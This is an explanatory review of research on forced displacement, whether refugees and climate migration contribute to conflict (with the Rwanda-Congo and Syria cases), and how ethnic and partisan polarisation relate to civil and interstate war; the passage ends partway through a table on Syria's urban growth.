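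At the end of June 2026, 118.2 million people, about one in 70 people worldwide, were living away from home because of war, persecution or serious disorder, according to *Figures at a glance* from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Of these, 69.4 million were displaced within their own country, 41.7 million were refugees and 8.6 million were waiting for a decision on an asylum claim. These figures add up to slightly more than the total because some Palestinian refugees in Gaza are also internally displaced.

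About 65% of refugees live in a country next to their own, and roughly four in five displaced people are in their home country or just across the border. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is an extreme example. According to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*, fighting there newly displaced 1.7 million people within the country in the first half of 2026, about 22 times as many as the 78,100 it drove abroad.

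The number of forcibly displaced people worldwide fell from 123.2 million to 117.8 million during 2025. UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) describes this as the first fall in a decade. Nearly 4.4 million refugees and more than 10 million internally displaced people returned that year. Returnees don't always reach safety. More than half of the 362,100 Syrians who returned in the first half of 2026 came from Lebanon, where a new war had broken out. Over 325,000 Lebanese fled to Syria between February and September.

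Displacement can be short. Nearly 1.1 million people in Lebanon left their homes in the first half of 2026, and 732,600 of them returned after the ceasefire in April. But 70% of the world's refugees have been in exile for at least five years.

### Why people leave when they do

In *Civil war violence and refugee outflows*, Fearon and Shaver (2020) find that almost 90% of the people who fled abroad between 1990 and 2017 came from countries with a significant civil conflict. They model the share of a population that flees in a given year as the share directly affected by violence, multiplied by the share of those people who decide to leave. That decision depends on how much the war has already destroyed and how much more violence people expect. A family whose house burns down may rebuild if it thinks the war is ending, but emigrate if it expects the soldiers to return next year.

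This explains why, in the data, doubling conflict deaths for one year raises the number of people who flee abroad that year by about 40%, while doubling deaths in every year of the war doubles the number who flee. Suppose a war kills 1,000 people and drives 20,000 abroad each year. If it killed 2,000 in just one of those years, about 28,000 people would flee abroad that year, but if it killed 2,000 every year, about 40,000 would flee each year.

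Researchers who look only at year-to-year changes will therefore underestimate how many people wars drive out. The climate studies that compare a place with itself over time could have a similar problem if people respond to the weather they expect as well as to the current year's weather.

In the median conflict, 18 people fled abroad for each recorded death, and in the middle half of conflicts the figure was between 9 and 41. UCDP's death counts are deliberately conservative, so the number of refugees per actual death is probably lower. More people flee per death when a rich country is nearby and when their own country is poor. After a bad harvest, however, evidence suggests that poverty keeps people from leaving. This is probably because someone looking for work needs money for the journey and for the weeks before the first wage, while someone running from gunfire can walk across the nearest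 border.

Even so, most people never leave. The median country with a civil war lost about 0.4% of its population as refugees over the whole war. The mean was higher, at 3.2%, because a few countries lost far more.

### How refugees could contribute to a war

Armed groups can use refugee camps as bases. Fighters can rest there, eat food that aid agencies supply, and recruit young men who have nothing else to do, while the army they are fighting can't legally cross the border to follow them. This is the most direct way mass migration leads to war, and it can happen even if only a small minority of the refugees take part.

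Refugees can also upset a delicate ethnic or religious balance. Lebanon divided power between Christians and Muslims, so the arrival of Palestinians, most of them Sunni Muslims, alarmed many Christians. Palestinian armed groups then used Lebanon as a base for attacks on Israel, and their presence helped cause the civil war that began in 1975.

Competition for land, jobs, firewood and clinics may cause violence too, especially if residents think that aid agencies treat the refugees better than them. This competition seems less likely to cause civil war, because angry residents would still need weapons, leaders and money to fight one.

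Finally, refugees can draw governments into conflict with each other. The home government may attack rebels across the border, or the host government may intervene to stop the arrivals. About 10 million people fled from East Pakistan to India in 1971. India went to war with Pakistan that December partly because it wanted to send them home, though it also wanted to weaken its rival. Idean Salehyan found in 2008 that refugee flows between two countries made military disputes between them more likely. Most such disputes are threats or border clashes well short of war.

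### The dispute over refugees and civil war

In *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* (2006), Idean Salehyan and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch tried to explain why a civil war in one country makes war in neighbouring countries more likely. Comparing countries since the mid-twentieth century, they found that those hosting more refugees from their neighbours had a higher risk of civil war. They thought refugees helped spread weapons, fighters and ideas, but stressed that the vast majority of refugees never take part in violence.

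Zhou and Shaver (2021), in *Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict*, reached the opposite conclusion with local data. They matched UNHCR data on the locations of refugee camps and settlements to 999 provinces in 70 countries. They then compared provinces with and without refugees, controlling for population, income, terrain, distance from the border, earlier conflict, fighting in neighbouring provinces and lasting differences between countries.

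| | Salehyan and Gleditsch | Zhou and Shaver |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Countries | Provinces |
| Period | From the mid-twentieth century | 1990–2018 (1990–2008 for new and continuing conflicts) |
| Measure of refugees | Number from neighbouring countries | Whether a province has a camp or settlement |
| Result | More civil war | No average increase in conflict |

A province without refugees had a 7.2% chance of a new conflict in a given year. Hosting refugees lowered that chance by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.7). It had no clear effect on whether existing conflicts continued, how many violent events occurred or how many people died in battle. Refugees might choose calmer provinces, which would hide any harm they caused, so Zhou and Shaver also examined provinces before they hosted refugees. These provinces were neither clearly calmer nor clearly more violent than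 others.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing countries instead of provinces. Most refugees stop in a neighbouring country, which may be at risk of war for other reasons, such as arms smuggling or an ethnic group that lives on both sides of the border. Researchers using national data also can't tell whether the fighting took place near the refugees.

The period studied also matters. When Zhou and Shaver repeated the 2006 analysis with more recent decades added, its result disappeared, even though they were still comparing countries. They don't know why. The end of the Cold War may be the reason, because during it the superpowers and their allies armed exiles such as the Afghan mujahideen in Pakistan and the Contras in Honduras. In that case, refugees could become more dangerous again if great powers resumed arming them.

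Zhou and Shaver also make a bolder claim, that refugees can reduce conflict by attracting aid, roads and clinics to neglected places. When all of a country's camps and settlements were in one province, the chance of a new conflict there fell from 8.9% to 3.9%. This result is less secure, because it disappears when the analysis uses a different map of conflict zones. Satellite images show that these provinces became brighter at night, a sign of development, but only by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

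The association also varies by place. Refugees were associated with more battle deaths in South Asia and fewer in western Asia. In Africa between 2010 and 2015, conflict was higher where refugees were few relative to the local population, but not where they were many. We would expect the opposite if numbers alone were the danger. Zhou and Shaver suggest this is because small groups attract little aid and are easier to attack.

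For most of the period, their data show only whether a province had a refugee camp or settlement, not the refugees' number, nationality or ethnicity, so the data can't be used to test whether a changed ethnic balance leads to war. They also leave out refugees scattered through cities.

The study's use of the logarithm of battle deaths is a bigger limitation for catastrophic risk. Taking the logarithm sensibly stops one extreme year from dominating the results, but it also means that a province with 100,000 deaths counts only about two and a half times as much as one with 100. Suppose refugees made nine provinces slightly safer and contributed to an enormous war in one other. The study could find no average effect even though the refugees' presence had led to many more deaths. Its results are good evidence that hosting refugees doesn't usually lead to war, but we can learn little from them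 about the size of the rare disasters.

### Migration caused by climate

Refugees from a war may bring fighters with them, but farmers leaving a drought are much less likely to. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 statistical studies and finds no general effect of climate-related migration on conflict in either direction.

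They do find that when people move to adapt to a changing climate, the risk of armed conflict and unrest can rise where they arrive, under certain environmental, social or political conditions. The risk can also fall in the places they leave, because migration relieves pressure there. A government that stops people from leaving a drought-stricken district might therefore prevent protests in its cities but increase fighting in the countryside.

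Displacement by floods and storms can raise the risk of unrest in developing countries and of violence between individuals. It can also make armed conflict more likely, but the evidence is stronger for existing conflicts continuing than for new ones starting. All the studies of displacement cover only the places where people arrive, so they would miss any benefit to the places people left.

Twenty studies are too few to support many firm conclusions, particularly since they focus on Africa and measure different kinds of migration and violence. Merschroth and colleagues also report that researchers know little about how conflict changes when people can't move at all.

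The evidence that drought leads to war by causing migration is therefore weak. In *Climate Security, Migration and Fragility*, a brief for the European Commission, Talò (2026) similarly describes climate change as worsening existing tensions and rarely causing violence or displacement directly.

### From the Rwandan genocide to the Congo wars

The Congo wars are the strongest case of refugees contributing to a major war. Unusually, historians can follow the same people through the whole chain of events, instead of piecing it together from studies of separate links.

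From 1959, violence against Rwanda's Tutsi minority drove hundreds of thousands of people into neighbouring countries, including Uganda. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up largely of those refugees and their children, invaded Rwanda from Uganda and started a civil war. In April 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority began a genocide. In about 100 days they killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, most of them Tutsi.

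The RPF won the war in July, and about 2 million people, nearly all Hutu, fled the country. More than a million went to eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where cholera and other diseases killed almost 50,000 of them in the first month.

The soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the Rwandan genocide fled with the refugees and took control of the camps. They decided who received food aid, killed refugees who tried to go home, trained recruits and raided Rwanda. The United Nations asked governments for troops to separate the fighters from the civilians, but hardly any offered to help. Some aid organisations, including the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, withdrew because they did not want to feed the killers.

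In the autumn of 1996 Rwanda and a Congolese rebel alliance it supported attacked the camps. More than 600,000 refugees went back to Rwanda. Hundreds of thousands more fled west, and Rwandan troops and their allies pursued and killed many of them. A UN investigation published in 2010 put the number of victims in the tens of thousands, while some researchers think more than 200,000 refugees died. The rebels overthrew Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, in May 1997. Their leader, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, then fell out with Rwanda, and a second war began in August 1998 that drew in the armies of at least six other African countries.

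The wars also had causes other than the camps. Mobutu's state was already collapsing, Uganda and Angola had their own disputes with him, and people in eastern Zaire had fought over land and citizenship in 1993, before the camps existed. The camps' role is clearest in the first war, because Rwanda attacked largely to remove the threat from them. The second war had more to do with the break between Kabila and his former sponsors, and with competition for minerals.

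### How many people died in the Congo

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated from household surveys that there were 5.4 million excess deaths in the Congo between August 1998 and April 2007. It attributed fewer than 10% of them to violence and most of the rest to diseases such as malaria and pneumonia.

As in Iraq, the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The organisation assumed that without the war 1.5 in every 1,000 people would have died each month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, objected that the Congo had been worse off than the average country before the war. With a baseline of 2 per 1,000, the estimate for the last six years of the period falls from 2.8 million to about 0.9 million, because a difference of 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people a month adds up to roughly 2 million deaths over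 six years in a country of about 60 million.

The demographers André Lambert and Louis Lohlé-Tart estimated a much lower toll, about 200,000 excess deaths between 1998 and 2004. The war probably caused hundreds of thousands of excess deaths and may have caused several million. Nobody knows how many of them would still have occurred if the camps had been disarmed in 1994.

### What made the camps in Zaire exceptional

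Refugees from Rwanda, Burundi and Zaire also fled to western Tanzania in the 1990s and increased its population by more than 50%. Tanzania did not have a civil war, and Zhou and Shaver cite evidence that some residents benefited from the extra trade and development. The number of refugees alone therefore can't explain what happened in Zaire.

In Zaire, an organised force that had just committed genocide ran the camps, a short distance from Rwanda, which it wanted to reconquer. Mobutu, an ally of the old Rwandan government, let its soldiers rearm. The new Rwandan government had good reason to fear these soldiers, and its army was strong enough to attack. Tanzania's state was more capable than Zaire's and sent more officials to the border region when the refugees came.

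Senior UNHCR officials told Zhou and Shaver that cases like Zaire, and Pakistan in the 1980s, are exceptions that attract most of the research. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the province-level data support their claim.

This suggests that governments can reduce the risk without turning refugees away. They can disarm fighters at the border, keep them out of the civilian camps and move the camps inland. A 1969 African treaty already commits host countries to settling refugees at a reasonable distance from the border. Disarmament is much easier in the first weeks, before fighters control the food supply, but it requires soldiers, and few governments want to send them.

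### Refugees as victims of their hosts

Violence between refugees and residents often starts with the residents or their government. Ato Onoma compared Guinea, Uganda and the Congo and found that politicians who stood to gain incited residents to attack refugees. In September 2000, after armed groups had raided Guinea from Sierra Leone and Liberia, President Lansana Conté blamed refugees in a broadcast. Police, soldiers and civilians then beat, robbed and raped refugees in the capital.

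Burcu Savun and Christian Gineste found a similar pattern around the world, with governments scapegoating refugees after terrorist attacks and other security crises. After Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, for example, Iranian officials accused Afghans of spying, and the country expelled hundreds of thousands of them within weeks. War can therefore displace the same people twice, even when the fighting doesn't drive them out the second time.

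Studies of civil war leave out much of this violence because it kills too few people to meet UCDP's threshold. Zhou and Shaver found no average increase in the organised killing of civilians where refugees lived, but they did not measure smaller attacks.

Aid to refugees can reduce the danger. Christian Lehmann and Daniel Masterson found that cash payments to Syrian refugees in Lebanon reduced violence involving them, although many people worry that such payments will make residents resent refugees. The refugees spent the money on local goods and services, which gave residents a reason to want them there.

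## Polarisation and war as causes of each other

Immigration, job losses and perhaps hostile posts online can deepen political divisions. Whether these divisions lead to war depends on which groups are divided. Countries with a few large ethnic groups have more civil conflict than others. The evidence that hostility between political parties leads to civil war is much weaker, and the evidence on wars between states is mixed. War can also unite people, but usually only briefly.

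### Why polarisation differs from diversity

A country with two large ethnic groups is less diverse than one with fifty small groups, but it may be more likely to have a civil war. In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published an index that captures the difference. In their model, as *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) explains, antagonism depends on how alienated people feel from other groups and how strongly they identify with their own. A common version of the index is:

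P = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ² nⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the shares of the population in groups i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the groups, for example in language or beliefs. For two people picked at random, the chance that the first is from group i and the second from group j is nᵢ × nⱼ. The first person's alienation from the second is dᵢⱼ, and the first person's identification with their own group is nᵢ, because people in the model are assumed to identify more strongly with larger groups. Multiplying these terms gives nᵢ²nⱼdᵢⱼ, and adding up the results for all pairs of groups gives the average antagonism in the country.

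The usual measure of diversity is fractionalisation, the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups. It ignores the distance between groups and gives no extra weight to large ones. In the table, the distance between any two groups is 1.

| Population | Polarisation | Fractionalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One group of 90% and one of 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
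| Ten groups of 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| A hundred groups of 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With two equal groups, there are two ordered pairs of groups, and each pair contributes 0.5² × 0.5, or 0.125, for a total of 0.25. With ten equal groups, there are 90 ordered pairs, and each contributes 0.1² × 0.1, or 0.001, for a total of 0.09. Increasing the number of equal groups beyond two therefore makes a population more diverse but less polarised.

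### Ethnic polarisation and civil conflict

In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) applied the index to 138 countries between 1960 and 2008. They measured the distance between ethnic groups by how far apart their languages are on a family tree. Spanish and Basque come from unrelated families, so the distance between them is 1. Spanish and Catalan share seven branches out of a possible 15, so their distance is only about 0.04 in the main version of the formula. If people were asked instead how far apart they feel, their answers would partly reflect past fighting.

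Moving a country from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarisation, with everything else at its average, raises its estimated five-year chance of a conflict that meets UCDP's 25-death threshold from 13% to 29%. For wars (1,000 deaths), the chance rises from just under 3% to just under 10%. More diverse countries also had more conflict, but that result disappeared with a different list of language groups. The result for polarisation held with that list, and allowing for income inequality did not change it.

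In the theory behind the test, from Esteban and Ray's *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, polarisation matters most when groups fight over something that loses no value when more people share it, such as political power or religious dominance. Diversity matters more when they fight over money, such as oil revenue, because each member of a smaller group gets a larger share. The data fit this prediction when Esteban and colleagues used autocracy to indicate fights over power and oil reserves to indicate fights over money.

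The index is much better at identifying countries at risk than at predicting when a war will start, because a country's ethnic make-up hardly changes from year to year. For the same reason, the researchers had to compare different countries, so other lasting differences could explain part of the result. Language is also a poor guide to some of the worst violence. Hutu and Tutsi speak the same language, so the formula sets the distance between them at zero and Rwanda scores as hardly polarised.

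### Disputed elections and weak courts

Ethnic polarisation in this sense describes the ethnic make-up of a country's population and need not involve any dislike between groups. Partisan polarisation can rise within a few years and could lead to violence by damaging the institutions that settle disputes peacefully.

*What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?* (McCoy and Press, 2022) found 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy became severely polarised for at least two years. In 26 of them, the country's democratic rating later fell a category, and 23 of those countries became autocracies. In 16 episodes, polarisation fell below the severe level, but it later returned to that level in seven of them. In the other ten, the country remained polarised and democratic.

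McCoy and Press do not claim that polarisation caused the breakdowns. They give no comparable figure for less polarised democracies, so the 50% rate can't show how much polarisation adds to the risk. The polarisation scores come from experts, who may rate a country as more divided because they know its democracy collapsed. Leaders who want more power also polarise voters on purpose, as McCoy and Press say happened in Turkey and Poland.

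There is a good theoretical reason to worry about courts in particular. In an invented example, a party that has just lost an election has a 45% chance of winning the next one and a 30% chance of seizing power by force, which would also harm the party. Waiting is better no matter how much the party hates its opponents, because hatred makes power equally more valuable whether the party wins it or seizes it. But if the winners take over the courts and the election commission, and the party's chance of winning the next election falls to 5%, force may become the better option. Hatred then matters a great deal, because it makes the party willing to accept more harm to gain power.

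Something like this happened in Ivory Coast in 2010. The election commission declared that the opposition candidate had won the presidency, but the Constitutional Council, led by an ally of the incumbent, threw out votes from the north and reversed the result. About 3,000 people died in the violence that followed. But the country had already been through a civil war, and former rebels still controlled the north. In Brazil, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in January 2023 after he lost an election, but the courts upheld the result and in 2025 convicted him of plotting a coup.

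Most of the 23 countries that became autocracies did not have a civil war as a result, but an autocracy can kill many people without one. Chile's military regime killed or "disappeared" about 3,000 people after the coup of 1973, and Argentina's killed many more after 1976. Datasets that count battle deaths leave out most of these victims.

### How many people support political violence

Much of the support for political violence that surveys often find among a large minority of Americans comes from measurement error. A 2022 study by Sean Westwood and colleagues, as summarised by the Polarization Research Lab, had a median estimate of 2.9% support, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys. One reason for the difference is that some respondents don't pay attention. If 10% of people answer a yes-or-no question at random, half of them will say yes, and true support of 3% will look like almost 8%.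 *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* (Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood, 2024) notes that researchers still disagree about how to use attention checks to correct for this.

Attentive respondents may still misunderstand the question. Ohio State Democracy Institute's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a survey in which an AI interviewer asked people what they had meant. Some had counted legal pressure as "force". According to the researcher's account in TribLive, almost 15% said violence could sometimes be justified, but only about 3% were thinking of the United States today. Others were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance.

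The number of questions also affects how much support for violence a survey finds. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Pear, 2026) reports on a 2022 survey that asked 8,620 Americans whether violence was justified for each of 17 political goals. Between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on the subgroup, and 25–27% of Democrats thought it was usually or always justified for at least one. If everyone opposed violence but had a 1% chance of ticking the wrong box on each question, about 16% would still appear to support it for at least one goal. The difference between the parties also depends on which goals the researchers chose. Fewer than 3% of respondents said they were very willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political reasons, with no clear difference between the parties.

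More recently, Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, reports that Americans' support for political violence and willingness to commit it fell before the November 2026 midterm elections, although supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement remained the most likely to justify it. *Americans have significant fears about voting* (2026), a survey by GPAHE, a group that campaigns against extremism, still found widespread concern about armed people at polling places. Such fears may themselves be dangerous. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that Americans greatly overestimated the other party's support for violence, and that correcting this reduced their own support for it.

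Reducing mutual dislike doesn't reliably have the same effect. In 2023 Jan Voelkel and colleagues reported that making Americans feel warmer towards the other party did not reduce their support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices. This is fairly strong evidence against a simple link from affective polarisation to violence, at least over the short periods that experiments cover.

Violence can occur even when few people support it. One percent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, and a single person can carry out an assassination. In 2025 gunmen killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. But a civil war requires an armed organisation. The Irish Republican Army probably had only a few hundred active members for much of the conflict in Northern Ireland, which killed about 3,500 people over three decades but never as many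 as 1,000 in a year.

### Divided countries and wars between states

A divided country might get into a war with another state because its leader wants a distraction, because nationalists take power, because its allies and enemies stop believing its promises, or because a rival wrongly thinks it is too divided to fight. Statistical studies of many countries support the first two explanations, but the results are contested. There is good evidence that polarisation makes a country's promises less credible, but not that this has led to wars. The evidence that rivals misjudge a divided country's readiness to fight is only indirect.

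The theory that leaders start wars to distract people from trouble at home is old and hard to test. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, describes the statistical results as mixed and often contradictory. He also examined Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, which should be easy cases for the theory, and concluded that it explained neither well. A narrower version has better support. *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior* finds that states already in a dispute over territory, rivers or the sea are more likely to threaten or use force when their inflation is high.

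The most detailed evidence comes from Ukraine. *Diversionary Escalation* (Ayers, Blair and colleagues, 2026) uses international monitors' records of about 1.8 million ceasefire violations and other incidents in the east of the country between 2015 and early 2022. After periods of more opposition protest in Russia, Russian-backed separatists committed more violence and Russian media coverage of Ukraine became more hostile. Something else, such as an approaching election, could have affected both the protests and the fighting. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) stresses that the study concerns escalation in an existing conflict, which is easier for a leader than starting a new war. The study also concerns protest against an autocrat, which is not the same as polarisation.

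The theory of diversionary war holds only if voters respond to trouble at home by wanting, or at least rewarding, a tougher foreign policy. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* tested part of this in a survey experiment in China and found that neither Covid-19 nor an economic slowdown made people's foreign policy views more aggressive. Diversion may work especially badly in a polarised democracy, because only the leader's own supporters rally behind them.

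The evidence on nationalist leaders is similarly uneven. In *Right-Wing Populist Leaders, Nationalist Rhetoric, and Dispute Initiation in International Politics*, Joo, Bolte and colleagues (2025) examined leaders from 1886 to 2014 and found that right-wing populists were more likely to start militarised disputes, but only in democracies with high public participation. They argue that these leaders stir up voters, who then expect action. Few such disputes become wars. In *Do Populists Escalate International Disputes?*, Destradi and Plagemann (2024) call the wider evidence inconclusive.

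Nationalist governments might also make war more likely by leaving international institutions that help settle disputes. But in a 2019 study of about 200 withdrawals since 1945, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found that disagreements with other members were a more important cause than nationalism. It is unclear whether these withdrawals made any war more likely.

Polarisation can make a country's promises less believable because the next government may break them. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) gives the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. While American diplomats were negotiating, Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter warning Iran's leaders that a future Republican president could easily reverse the deal. Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Myrick asks whether a deal with support from both parties would have lasted and prevented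 the war of 2026, but does not claim that it would have.

Polarisation also weakens restraints on leaders. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to an imaginary crisis. People tended to approve of a response when the president came from their own party and disapprove of the same response when the president came from the other party. If a leader's supporters will back almost any decision, fear of losing votes is less likely to deter the leader from a reckless one.

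A rival may also attack because it wrongly expects a divided country to give in. The closest evidence comes from research on disputes between rivals from 1918 to 2007, described by Binghamton University. According to this research, foreign rivals are tempted to test new leaders, who then act more aggressively to avoid looking weak. The research concerns changes of leader rather than polarisation, so it supports only part of the argument.

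### Whether war unites or divides

A foreign threat can cause a large, sudden rise in support for a country's leader, known as a rally effect. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that Ukrainians' trust in President Volodymyr Zelensky rose from 37% shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion to 90% three months later, then fell to 52% by December 2024.

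Popularity is only a rough guide to polarisation. Myrick tested more directly whether crises unite the parties, in work published in 2021 and in her dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics*. She first trained a computer model to predict American legislators' party from speeches they had made since 1873 about foreign adversaries. If a crisis united the parties, the model's predictions should have become less accurate. There was some sign of this in older crises, but none in recent ones. She then compared Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of the president in 1,457 polls from 1953 to 2012. The gap narrowed slightly during crises, by 0.15–0.25 standard deviations, but about half of that effect had gone by the next poll, usually a week or two later.

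In 2019 Myrick also gave 2,500 Americans a report about the threat from China. Reading it narrowed the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by only 1–3 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Republicans and Democrats agreed more about the danger when the report came from nonpartisan experts. When the same report came from the Trump administration, the disagreement between them was about twice as large as among people who had read nothing. A later experiment, *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, also found no measurable change in affective polarisation, and its results cast doubt on the idea that such threats make Americans more divided.

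In these experiments, people only read about a threat, and an invasion could have a much larger effect. But an actual war didn't unite Americans in 2026. In April, Myrick reported that a large majority of Democrats opposed Trump's actions in Iran and a large majority of Republicans supported them, even though he had campaigned against foreign interventions.

People who experience violence often become more cooperative. Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies in 2016, with data from more than 40 countries, and found that people more directly affected by war were more likely to join community groups and help others. They seem to help mainly members of their own group, so after a civil war, stronger loyalty within each group could leave the country more divided.

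Political violence can divide people for generations. Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin interviewed three generations of Crimean Tatar families, whom Stalin's government had deported in 1944. Descendants of those who suffered most identified more strongly with their ethnic group and were more hostile to Russia. Memories of such violence may help explain why a recent civil war is one of the best predictors of another, though poverty and leftover weapons could produce the same pattern.

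## How migration, polarisation and war acted together in Syria and Europe

Syria is the usual example of a climate shock leading to migration, polarisation and war. In the best-known version, climate change caused a drought, farmers fled to the cities, their arrival helped start an uprising, the uprising became a civil war, and refugees from the war divided Europe. There is good evidence for the steps from the civil war onwards, but much less for the earlier ones. There is little sign that Europe's divisions led to more war.

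### Two theories of how crises reinforce one another

Lawrence and colleagues propose a set of loops that begins with economic turmoil. Turmoil helps populist leaders take power, weaken the rule of law and blame foreigners and minorities. These leaders cut ties with the world economy, which worsens the turmoil, and they grow stronger by blaming enemies for it. They also cooperate less with other countries, which slows action on climate change. Extreme weather then drives migrants towards richer countries, where their arrival increases support for nationalism and leads to violence against them. Wars produce more refugees, more nationalism and more turmoil.

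Many of these loops include nationalism, so Lawrence and colleagues expect people's ideological reactions to matter a great deal. But they chose which causal links to draw, so the number of loops that include nationalism reflects their hypotheses and isn't evidence for them. They name seven countries where turmoil and authoritarian rule have reinforced each other, including Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka, but don't measure the effect in any of them. They expect the loop through climate migration to develop over the coming decades.

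Spaiser, Juhola and colleagues (2024), in *Negative social tipping dynamics resulting from and reinforcing Earth system destabilization*, describe five processes that environmental damage could push past a tipping point:

- anomie, a breakdown of social norms, trust and ties
- radicalisation and polarisation
- displacement
- conflict
- financial destabilisation

Each process could reinforce itself. For example, when enough people leave a village, life gets harder for those who stay, so more of them leave. The processes could also trigger one another, and all five could make it harder to protect the environment.

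The paper gathers evidence that some of these processes spread in self-reinforcing ways, but its evidence on how one leads to another is much weaker. It cites only one study for the claim that hosting displaced people leads to radicalisation and polarisation. Spaiser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not directly studied tipping in anomie, that the links between the processes are poorly understood, and that people can usually identify a tipping point only after passing it.

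### Climate change and the drought

*Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2015) estimates that human influence on the climate made a three-year drought as severe as that of 2007–10 two to three times as likely. If so, human influence would account for between half and two-thirds of such droughts (1 − 1/2 and 1 − 1/3), though nobody could tell whether the 2007–10 drought would have happened anyway. The estimate relies on a century-long decline in rainfall that climate models also predict.

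Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, object that the rainfall data cover a region that includes parts of 14 other countries. Only 5 of the region's 25 weather stations show a significant drying trend, and the region overall shows none between 1931 and 1998. The apparent trend comes mostly from one dry decade, 1999–2008.

The drought was also shorter and more local than many accounts suggest. In the winter of 2007/08, Deir ez-Zor in the north-east had only 12% of its normal rain. But Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than usual over the three driest years. Rainfall in the north-east was close to normal or better in 2009/10, a year before the uprising.

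Drought depends on heat as well as rainfall, because heat dries the soil even when rainfall stays the same. *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023) reports that the water researcher Peter Gleick made a similar point in reply to Selby and colleagues. The climate scientist Benjamin Cook concludes from a longer record of dryness that natural variation probably can't explain the recent drought, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Syria's Drought Likely Its Most Severe in More than 900 Years*, but his study does not identify the cause. Hendrix (2017) agrees with much of the criticism of the claim that climate change led to war in Syria through drought and migration, but finds the case for a climate influence on the drought convincing. Climate change probably made the drought more likely or more severe, but the estimate that it made such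 a drought two to three times more likely is uncertain.

### The drought and flight from the land

Kelley and colleagues write that the drought displaced as many as 1.5 million people. Selby and colleagues traced this figure to a short news report that quoted one Syrian official. They suspect he meant the number of people the drought affected, which the United Nations put at 1.3 million. The UN and the Syrian government usually estimated that 40,000–60,000 families had moved, or roughly 200,000–500,000 people. Some of them would have moved anyway, since about 135,000 people a year were already leaving the countryside for the cities in 2000–05.

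Farmers had other problems during the drought. In May 2008 the government removed fuel subsidies, and fuel prices more than quadrupled overnight. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices at least tripled. A late frost also damaged the 2008 wheat crop, and a new law let landowners evict tenants immediately. Selby and colleagues think these economic changes probably caused more migration than the drought, partly because farmers irrigated most of the wheat in Hasakah, the province that most of the migrants left.

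However, irrigation pumps need fuel, and farmers have to pump more when it doesn't rain. The drought and the fuel price may therefore have done more harm together than they would have separately, as in a polycrisis. Nobody appears to have estimated this joint effect.

Other researchers point to earlier causes or to causes outside Syria. In *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War, Part II*, Selby (2018) attributes the migration to an agrarian crisis that began before the drought, as farmers exhausted the groundwater and ploughed poor land. Angermayr and colleagues also describe a satellite study in which Arnon Karnieli and colleagues blame Turkey for holding back water from the Euphrates.

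Satellite images also cast doubt on the idea that Syrian farming collapsed. *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus* (Eklund, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) found that cropland recovered quickly after 2009. *The role of drought in Syrian war was exaggerated* (2022), a summary of this research, adds that there was no sign of people abandoning land on a large scale, which suggests that the migrants went back. But land can return to use without the people who once worked it, for instance if a larger landowner takes over. The images are therefore better evidence against a collapse of farming than against lasting migration. Together with other causes, the drought did lead people to migrate, but far fewer than 1.5 million.

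### Migrants and the uprising

Kelley and colleagues argue that drought migrants worsened unemployment and crowding on the edges of Syria's cities, and imply that these migrants made up about half of urban growth in 2003–10. Selby and colleagues roughly estimate their share at 4–12%.

| Source of change in Syria's urban population, 2003–10 | People |
|---|---|
| Births minus deaths | +1.5 million |
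| Refugees from Iraq | +1.5 million |
| Ordinary migration from the countryside | +1 million |
| End of seasonal work in Lebanon | +0.2 million |
| Extra migration from the north-east in 2008–09 | +0.2 to 0.5 million |
| Emigration | −0.45 million |

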